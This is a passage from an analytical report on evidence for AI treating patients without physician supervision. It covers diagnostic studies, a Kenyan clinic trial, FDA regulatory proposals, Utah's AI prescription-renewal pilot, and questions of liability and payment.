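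The program was not an LLM, and a modern system would probably do better. The example still shows that checking each decision is a separate job from checking the system's overall record. A hospital that stops checking each decision needs to be very good at checking the overall record.

### Average accuracy and rare disasters

The formula counts all mistakes as equal. Vaccaro and colleagues write that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping people involved even when AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors.

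In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI makes 100 mistakes, five of which would kill the patient. A supervising doctor corrects 40 of the mistakes but changes 45 correct decisions to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If the corrections include four of the five deadly mistakes and the new errors are all minor, the doctor has saved four lives despite lowering accuracy. If the doctor corrects only trivial mistakes and one of the new errors is fatal, supervision has lowered accuracy and caused an additional death.

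The argument for supervision therefore depends on doctors being especially good at catching dangerous mistakes. Little evidence shows that they are, and some suggests the opposite. They may still be, since doctors are more on guard when a patient reports chest pain than when one reports a runny nose.

In a small British study, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Working alone, they caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI they caught only 39%. A supervisor is supposed to catch such misses, but the readers seem to have taken the lack of an AI flag as a sign that there was no cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

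The Cedars-Sinai visits don't show that supervision reduced harm either, since the doctors' final decisions were potentially harmful at least as often as the AI's suggestions. But there were so few potentially harmful decisions on either side that the study was too small to settle the question. Settling it would take an experiment with thousands of cases that counts serious errors separately from other errors.

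Hospitals can have doctors review only the decisions the AI is least sure about. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in the tenth of cases it is least sure about and about 93% of the time in the rest. A doctor who reviews every case improves the results only if the share of the AI's mistakes they correct is more than nine times the share of its correct decisions they spoil. If the doctor reviews only the least certain tenth, that ratio has to be above 1.5, and the doctor can spend ten times as long on each case.

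A hospital could also require review of every case in which a mistake might be fatal, however confident the AI is. This would miss the AI's confident errors in cases that look harmless, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the rest.

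## Do results on written cases carry over to real patients?

Results on written cases carry over only in part. When AI and doctors both read the records of real emergency patients, AI diagnoses better, but by a smaller margin than on teaching cases. In a study where AI questioned real patients before a clinic visit, its diagnoses and plans were about as good as the doctors'. In the largest trial to follow patients afterward, an AI assistant improved what clinicians wrote down, but researchers could not show that patients did better. None of these studies left AI in sole charge of patients.

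### The records of 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two senior internists on 76 randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model and the doctors read the same text from each patient's record at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time.

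| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the shares of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

Two other internists graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, so bias for or against AI is unlikely to explain the result. But the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence. At triage, o1 was right on nine more patients than the better doctor, but on only two more at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

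These results weaken the objection that AI looks good only after doctors have done the initial work on a case. On CPC cases, o3 did poorly when it had only the first few facts, but here o1 had its biggest lead when the record contained the least information. The illnesses of randomly chosen emergency patients are probably more ordinary than those in a teaching series, and the graders accepted diagnoses that were close but not exact.

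Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working. The AI correctly identified the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as the explanation.

In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says the models' diagnostic skill is not just a product of vignettes. That seems correct for reading records, but a record contains only what somebody noticed and typed. Rodman says LLMs are good at combining information a doctor has collected, and at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but bad at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning other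 people. Brodeur and colleagues give the same warning about sounds and images, including how distressed a patient seems. Rodman also doubts that AI would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

Diagnosis is also only part of an emergency doctor's job. The more pressing decisions are how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, but the study did not test them. The two doctors were internists giving a second opinion from text, so the result is weak evidence of how an emergency physician performs at the bedside.

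In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that nobody had analyzed which patients the AI got wrong. It got about 25 wrong at triage. If these patients were mostly elderly or spoke little English, a hospital could send similar patients straight to a doctor, but if they had nothing in common, it would have no easy way to protect such patients.

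Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, wants evidence that these tools avoid unnecessary tests. The scoring could not provide this evidence because, like top-10 accuracy, it did not penalize bad guesses. Brodeur and colleagues ask hospitals that adopt such systems to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports another experiment, in which an AI agent had to look for information in the records itself as it worked through simulated emergency visits. The visits were based on real patients with one of eight diagnoses. On 311 of these cases, the agent was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten doctors. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors requested 38.3%. Software generated the patients' replies from their discharge summaries, so the replies drew on text that already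 singled out the facts that mattered.

### The written cases in the same study

Brodeur and colleagues also tested an earlier model, o1-preview, in five experiments on written material. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 CPC cases and included it in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3%. It earned full marks for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors.

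The gap was widest in management, where o1-preview had a median score of 89% and doctors using ordinary references had 34%. The vignettes and the doctors' answers came from Goh and colleagues' second trial, whose scoring favored long answers. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the study, allenlimd argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to a better model. But GPT-4 also writes at length and scored only 42% on the same vignettes, so length alone cannot explain o1-preview's score.

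For the measure closest to safety, the researchers had a list of diagnoses too dangerous to miss in 18 cases. At the triage stage, o1-preview typically named 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. Its lead in diagnosis on another set of six vignettes, 97% against 74%, could also be due to chance.

The researchers became more cautious. An early version of the paper was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version in *Science* dropped "Superhuman" from the title. Arjun Manrai, another senior researcher on the study, told NPR that nobody involved thinks the findings support replacing doctors.

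### When members of the public use a chatbot

A patient using AI alone has to describe the problem, answer the AI's questions and act on its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how much accuracy is lost in those steps. It is the Oxford study that Wachter cites, and almost certainly the February 2026 research that Whyte described to WIRED.

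The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

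When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Much of the accuracy disappeared during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of chats, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, which came out later in only seven of those chats. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

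Users also left out some correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, and only about a third of these were correct. The ones users chose to write down were correct only slightly more often, so users apparently couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad.

The models were much worse at deciding what the patient should do than at naming the disease. Given the full scenario, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Better communication between users and models would not have fixed this alone. For a patient at home with a headache, knowing whether to go to the hospital matters more than knowing the name of the disease.

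Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection to the scripted illnesses has some merit, since a person with a real headache knows when it started and has more reason to answer carefully. But the control group worked from the same scripts and did better at naming conditions. The scripts also don't easily explain why people ignored correct suggestions.

A better defense of the JAMA article is that these were general chatbots from 2024, which mostly waited for users to volunteer information. AMIE asks for information, and in Google's tests with actors it obtained what it needed. A system built to question patients should lose less accuracy than GPT-4o did, and current models may also do better.

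Tests with simulated patients can't confirm how well LLMs will work with real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with LLMs playing the users. The simulated users got better results than the real people had, and their scores were only weakly related to the real ones. This is a reason to be careful with Microsoft's SDBench, whose gatekeeper is also an LLM. According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues concluded that current LLMs are not ready for direct patient care.

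### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The trial that Ranji cites against the JAMA article followed patients after they left the clinic. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research center that supported the trial, describes it as one of the world's first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and is not a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 officers to use the assistant, which checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice they could ignore. The other 51 used the same record system without the assistant.

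Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients joined the trial. The main outcome was **treatment failure** within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported problems without knowing which officers had the AI assistant.

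Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant, and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw numbers slightly favor care without AI, and the adjusted ones favor care with it. This can happen because the researchers randomized officers within clinics, which left the two groups with different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the assistant and 401 to the group without it. The adjusted estimate is the better one, but it is not strong evidence of a benefit because its direction changed after adjustment.

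### Could the trial have detected a useful effect?

The study could have detected only a very large reduction in treatment failure. The researchers chose a sample size that would probably reveal an effect if the assistant cut treatment failure in half, from 2% to 1%. Few changes to a clinic do that much good, especially when treatment failure is already so rare.

The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be well worth having. The LLM cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so preventing five failures would cost $8 each. This excludes software and staff costs, but it would still be cheap with them included.

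Under the researchers' assumptions, a trial would need around 40,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. They estimate that it would need more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death. Ranji writes that AI did not affect treatment failure, but the trial shows only that any benefit was probably modest.

The written records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of the record showing an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and the odds of it showing an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. These gains may overstate the change in care, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes. Among patients with fever, for instance, officers with the assistant made the right decision about antibiotics 42% of the time, compared with 46% for officers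 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, had already found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI support in a study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics. It is therefore fairly well established that AI support improves the decisions recorded at these clinics, but not that it improves patients' health.

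One reason may be that officers often didn't take the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the assistant's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified only 28% of the time.

Emanuel could fairly cite this as a case of people wasting good advice. But the experts also rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 of the 1,000 alerts, and an AI working alone would have acted on all 42. Whether patients would have been better off depends on whether the benefit of following the good advice that officers ignored would have outweighed the harm from those 42 mistakes.

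During the trial, 27 patients went to the hospital and six died. Reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the assistant. That is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

The clinics also differ from the ones the JAMA article is about. Clinical officers have less training than doctors, which should give AI more room to help. But Penda already audits its care regularly, so there may have been less to improve than in other Kenyan clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes the researchers' caution that the result still needs testing in richer countries.

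### AI that talks to real patients

In most of the studies described so far, AI had contact only with text, actors or volunteers. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE questioned 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment and was told what might be wrong. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers kept from the patients and their clinicians. The clinicians received the chat transcript and a summary before seeing the patient as usual.

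A doctor watched every chat live and was to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of being hurt, the conversation badly upset the patient, AMIE might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. The doctor didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats. In three, the doctor added something for the patient, once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as a future one.

None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If every visit had included a chat, more than 40 chats would have needed stopping at that rate. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't speak English as their main language or had no computer.

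Eight weeks later, three internists worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, and put it first for 56%. But for 52 of the 98, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it was a clinician's judgment. The clinician might have read AMIE's list before making that judgment, which could have raised AMIE's score.

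Doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. That does not fit well with Microsoft's claim that AI chooses tests at lower cost, but AMIE could not examine the patients or see their medical records, so it had reason to consider more possibilities and suggest more tests. The clinicians had that information as well as AMIE's summary.

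Even so, AMIE no longer had the large lead over doctors that it had in the studies with actors, probably in part because the clinicians this time did not have to type to their patients. AI's lead has also been smaller in other tests that come closer to practice, including Microsoft's emergency cases and the study of 76 emergency patients. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but written cases probably give AI part of its advantage by removing things that doctors are good at using.

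A patient's stated problem can also mislead. Two people in the study had to drop out during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or mental health concern, and the clinic's record gave a different reason for the visit. In both cases the real concern came out in the conversation with AMIE. However, real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had, and fewer than half felt it was honest and trustworthy.

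Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues describe other uses of AI with patients. The health company Alan has a chatbot, and a doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Researchers have also had patients talk to an LLM before seeing a specialist. The consultations became more efficient and patients felt that their care was better coordinated, but these findings don't show whether their health improved.

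AMIE questioned patients but did not treat them, and doctors also have the final say at Cedars-Sinai and in Microsoft's planned hospital study. So outside narrow tasks such as the insulin trial, there is almost no evidence about what happens when an AI makes a mistake and nobody corrects it.

### Do the rules hold back the needed trials?

Emanuel says evidence from real care is lacking because there are no suitable rules on regulation, liability and payment. This is convincing for AI working alone. Somebody needs legal authority to prescribe a drug, and a hospital would want to know who pays if an AI sends home a patient who is having a heart attack.

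Unclear rules explain much less about the lack of trials that follow patients whose doctors use AI. Agweyu and colleagues ran such a trial without new laws, because the officers kept the final decision. Kenya's regulator decided that the assistant fell outside its responsibilities. They considered extending the trial to measure serious harm, but stopped when they found that it would need too many patients. Clearer rules would help with a trial of AI alone, but they wouldn't make it smaller or cheaper.

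### A trial that would test the claim

Testing the JAMA article's central claim would take a trial with three groups of patients, or arms:

- **AI alone:** the AI questions the patient, orders tests, makes the diagnosis and prescribes from an agreed list of drugs.
- **AI-aided physician:** a doctor makes the decisions with advice from the same AI, after training in how to use it.
- **Physician:** a doctor works with the usual references and colleagues but without an LLM.

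Nurses would measure blood pressure, take samples and do simple examinations in all three arms, so that the AI would have physical findings to work from. Comparing AI alone with AI-aided physicians would test the claim itself. The third arm, ordinary care, is necessary because both of the others could have worse results. It may also be the hardest to run, since most American doctors already use AI for something. Each doctor should stay in one arm throughout, as the officers did in Kenya, because a doctor who had used the AI might remember its advice when later treating patients without it.

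Urgent care would be a sensible place to start a trial, with a mix of patients that includes people who have several illnesses, speak little English or have nothing seriously wrong. Researchers should count each patient's result in the arm where that patient started, even if the AI working alone hands a difficult case to a doctor. Otherwise, handing off the hardest patients could improve the AI's results, which is a weakness of the Cedars-Sinai comparison.

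A trial's main outcome should be what happened to the patient within about 30 days. It could combine unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, late diagnoses of serious conditions, and serious harm from a treatment or test. People who don't know which arm a patient was in should judge these events. A further check after a year would pick up missed cancers, and a trial in chronic illness would need to run even longer. Researchers should also record the number of tests, the cost, and whether patients trusted the care.

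If 10% of patients had a bad outcome with AI-aided physicians and 8% with AI alone, about 3,200 patients per arm, or just under 10,000 in total, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Rare, serious harm is much harder to study. If five in 1,000 patients suffer serious harm under a doctor's care, ruling out even one extra case per 1,000 with AI alone would take almost 80,000 patients in each arm. No hospital could run a trial that large before first use, so the AI would need close monitoring for years after a successful trial.

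Safety rules can interfere with a test of AI alone, because if a doctor watches every conversation, the AI is supervised. One solution is to start with a small supervised stage like the AMIE study, and then let the supervising doctor step in only for dangers defined in advance. Each intervention would count as a failure of the AI. Patients could ask for a doctor at any time, and anyone with signs of an emergency would go straight to one.

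An independent board should also have the power to stop the trial, and limits on serious harm should be set before the first patient joins. In Kenya, such a board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients. The researchers would have to keep the same version of the AI throughout or agree beforehand on how to handle updates, since a model could easily be out of date before the last patient's follow-up.

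If AI alone and physicians using AI performed equally well, that would count against the JAMA article's prediction of better care. But hospitals could still remove the doctor from some visits, because they would get the same results at a lower price.

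## What would have to be settled before AI treats patients alone

Before AI can treat patients alone in the United States, someone has to approve it, take responsibility for its mistakes and pay for the care it provides. Doctors also have to keep the skills to take over when the AI fails. By late 2026, regulators, courts and insurers had settled none of this. Utah had gone furthest by letting an AI renew prescriptions, but doctors were still checking every renewal seven months into the program.

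A hypothetical case illustrates what these decisions would mean for a patient. A 66-year-old woman has taken chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug, for two years. In April an urgent care clinic tests her blood because of a stomach complaint, and the result shows that her kidneys have become much weaker. The clinic sends the result to a family doctor who has retired, and nobody tells her.

In June she asks an AI for a 90-day renewal. The AI confirms from pharmacy records that she has collected her pills on time, asks about side effects and new illnesses, and renews the prescription without a clinician's review. In August she goes to the hospital with dangerously low sodium and further kidney damage. A doctor who had seen the April result would have repeated the test and might have changed the drug.

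### What the FDA has proposed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The day after the JAMA article appeared, the agency released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather public comment. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it. According to a client briefing from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many companies had expected draft guidance, and formal policy may now take months or years.

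The FDA suggests judging a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs by itself for a stroke. An AI that only advises people on whether to go to the hospital with chest pain is still high-risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk.

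If an AI renewed the woman's prescription, it would count as acting alone, and the possible harm would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale. But Covington points out that the FDA did not say how much evidence each level of risk would require, or even which AI functions count as medical devices.

The agency's idea for testing is based on how doctors qualify. Examiners test doctors on a range of skills, not on every illness they may see, and supervisors then watch them at work. An AI company would first put its product through standard tests of up to ten abilities, such as noticing emergencies, asking the right follow-up questions and adjusting doses for weak kidneys. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. This could involve anything from running the AI on old records to a randomized trial, so not every product would need a study that follows patients.

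An AI could pass the kidney test easily and still harm the woman, because the test would supply her blood result, while in June the AI had only the pharmacy record. The FDA wants companies to test the finished product as patients will use it, which should help. One method it suggests, **shadow deployment**, would suit this problem well. The AI works on real requests but nobody acts on its answers, so researchers could compare each decision with the patient's full record.

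The FDA also has to choose whom to compare the AI with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A panel with time to think would ask when the woman last had a blood test. A typical doctor working through a queue of renewals might not, so an AI that missed her kidney problem could fail against the panel but pass against the typical doctor. One argument for the lower standard is that half of doctors are below the median, and their patients would be no worse off with an AI that met it, though patients of the better half might be.

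The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, which is the idea most likely to let AI treat patients alone sooner. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024, argues that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring also picks up failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money, but its argument is sound for rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 hides a problem like the woman's, a test on 250 patients has a 78% chance of including no such case.

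But monitoring works only if somebody connects the harm to the AI. The woman's kidneys get worse over two months, and the hospital that treats her has no particular reason to contact the company that renewed her pills.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November and still had to develop its policy. The agency may already be letting some devices reach patients before their safety is proven. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondhand summary of a STAT story, describes a pilot that gives patients access to generative AI devices first, with proof of safety due later.

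The agency has also cleared at least one product that uses an LLM, and UpDoc is the company behind it. According to Innolitics, the product has a conversational interface but follows a fixed protocol under clinicians' supervision. This makes it much like the app in the insulin trial and very different from an AI that decides on treatment by itself.

### Licensing an AI

FDA authorization would let a company sell its product but would not let the AI prescribe, because state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Several researchers have therefore proposed licensing AI itself, and the FDA cites the proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, among others. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who also favors a license, says medicine needs common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practice.

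Utah is considering a version of this. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, outlines a model in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then police it for as long as it practices. Another option in the slides keeps the AI under a doctor's oversight.

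A license has advantages over a one-time approval. A state could limit an AI to certain drugs or illnesses, widen the limits as evidence came in, and suspend it after a serious mistake, as licensing boards already do with people.

But an exam reveals less about an AI than about a doctor. A doctor who diagnoses well has usually also learned to order the right tests, whereas Claude Opus 5 diagnosed well in KlinikeBench but often left out required tools. An AI's mistakes can also harm more people, since a gap in a licensed AI's knowledge of kidneys could affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

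Updates are another difficulty, since the AI that passed the exam may not be the one treating patients a year later. The FDA suggests repeating the original tests after a change. It also asks what should happen when the developer of the underlying model makes the change, because the company selling the medical product may not have asked for it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to relax particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement of this kind with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

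Patients in Utah's pilot name their drug and a pharmacy, upload an identity document and a selfie, and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI checks their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It can issue a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, but it cannot start a new drug or change the treatment. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

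Doctronic's agreement with Utah for AI prescription renewals has three phases. In the first, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so Fortune (2026) was premature in announcing in January that AI was prescribing there with "no doctor required". Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs under a later agreement with the state, has to meet numerical targets before the checks on its renewals are relaxed. The table takes Doctronic's phases from Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and Legion's from the Utah Department of Commerce.

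| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors approve every renewal | Doctors approve the first 250 requests and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time |
| 2 | The company checks 10% of cases | Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterward and must agree more than 99% of the time |
| 3 | Random sampling | Monthly random sampling |

In its first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

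State officials say clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's first target. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

On these figures, about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals would be ones that neither doctor was ready to approve. If the AI performs the same way in the second phase, the looser 10% check will pick up about three of them, and the other 27 will go through with no doctor asking for more information.

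Agreement between doctors and the AI is a poor test for a case like the woman's, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A reviewer who never saw the April blood test could easily have approved her renewal, and the case would have counted as a success. Some reviewers did notice such gaps and asked for missing information, including laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

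Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew about this weakness. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, lists creatinine (the usual blood test of kidney function) and new kidney disease among the things a pharmacy record may not reveal. The office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit. It chose instead to have the company recommend these steps and ask patients who refuse why.

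The office defended the milder rule mainly by arguing that a strict one would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate, and that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. But the same memo proposes a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone and regular doctor visits for those on certain blood thinners, so the list evidently still included drugs for which the record is important. The proposed blood test would probably have revealed the woman's kidney problem in time.

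The memo also compares the AI with existing practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. If these doctors and pharmacists would have missed the woman's kidney problem too, the AI did not make her care worse. The office admits that this defense is incomplete, because past results matter most in long-term illness.

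The case for moving faster is that some people go without medication because they have trouble getting a prescription. The office cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, a co-chief executive of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would mean about 37,500 deaths. An AI could prevent only some of these, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug. But new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and an AI could renew a prescription in minutes.

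The case for delay is that nobody has properly measured the benefits or the harm yet. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gave no robust evidence of benefit and reported no serious safety incidents. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and it might never hear about the harm to the woman.

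Doctors in the state were also angry that nobody had consulted them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterward, and it called for the program's suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose renewals without a doctor until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective. The state continued the program but set up a working group with the board.

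*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and Utah has asked its licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use soon leads to much wider use.

### Who answers for the mistake

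To win an ordinary malpractice suit, the woman would have to show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonable clinician would have and that this caused her injury. If no clinician reviewed the renewal, she could try to hold Doctronic to the same standard, or argue that its AI is a defective product. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

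Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves every legal remedy for people harmed by the AI, including the right to sue. It also allows the state to end the program at any time and for any reason. Ending the program would be much quicker than revoking a doctor's license, but it would not compensate an injured patient.

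Doctronic's terms of service were much less generous. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since a renewal cost $4, the woman could have recovered at most $200 for her kidney damage. In its May memo, the state's AI office asked for the malpractice clause to be removed and for renewals to be exempt from the cap, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The state later told its licensing board that the terms had changed to clarify liability. Doctronic says it also has malpractice insurance for its AI.

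She could still lose. The company could argue, with support from the state's own memo, that a busy doctor would have renewed the drug too. The urgent care clinic that sent her result to a retired doctor might also bear part of the blame.

Adding a human reviewer makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but that person may not be the right one. If a Doctronic doctor had approved the woman's renewal, that doctor would have been an obvious person to sue. But the company decided which records the AI would look at, what it would ask and how many cases the doctor had to review. The doctor would have real control only with the full record, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse a renewal without upsetting an employer.

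Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because they argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate those products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This fits the woman's case well, since her AI followed its instructions and the mistake was the company's decision to let it renew this drug without a recent blood test.

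Courts cannot settle the law before AI is allowed to treat patients alone, because they rule on injuries that have already happened. Legislators could act first by making the company liable for renewals that no clinician reviewed and requiring it to carry enough insurance to cover a serious injury. These rules would not need new evidence about accuracy, and they would give companies a strong reason to look for problems like the woman's before a patient finds them.

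### Who pays

American insurers mostly pay licensed professionals for listed services, at prices that reflect the professionals' time and costs. An AI has no license to bill under. A few narrow exceptions exist, such as software that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes, but no general category covers a consultation or prescription without a clinician. Utah lists reimbursement among the policy areas it still has to examine.

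If an insurer pays for a visit only when a doctor signs off on it, clinics have a financial reason to keep a doctor in the process whether or not the doctor improves the care. The result could be a nominal reviewer who takes the blame without having control.

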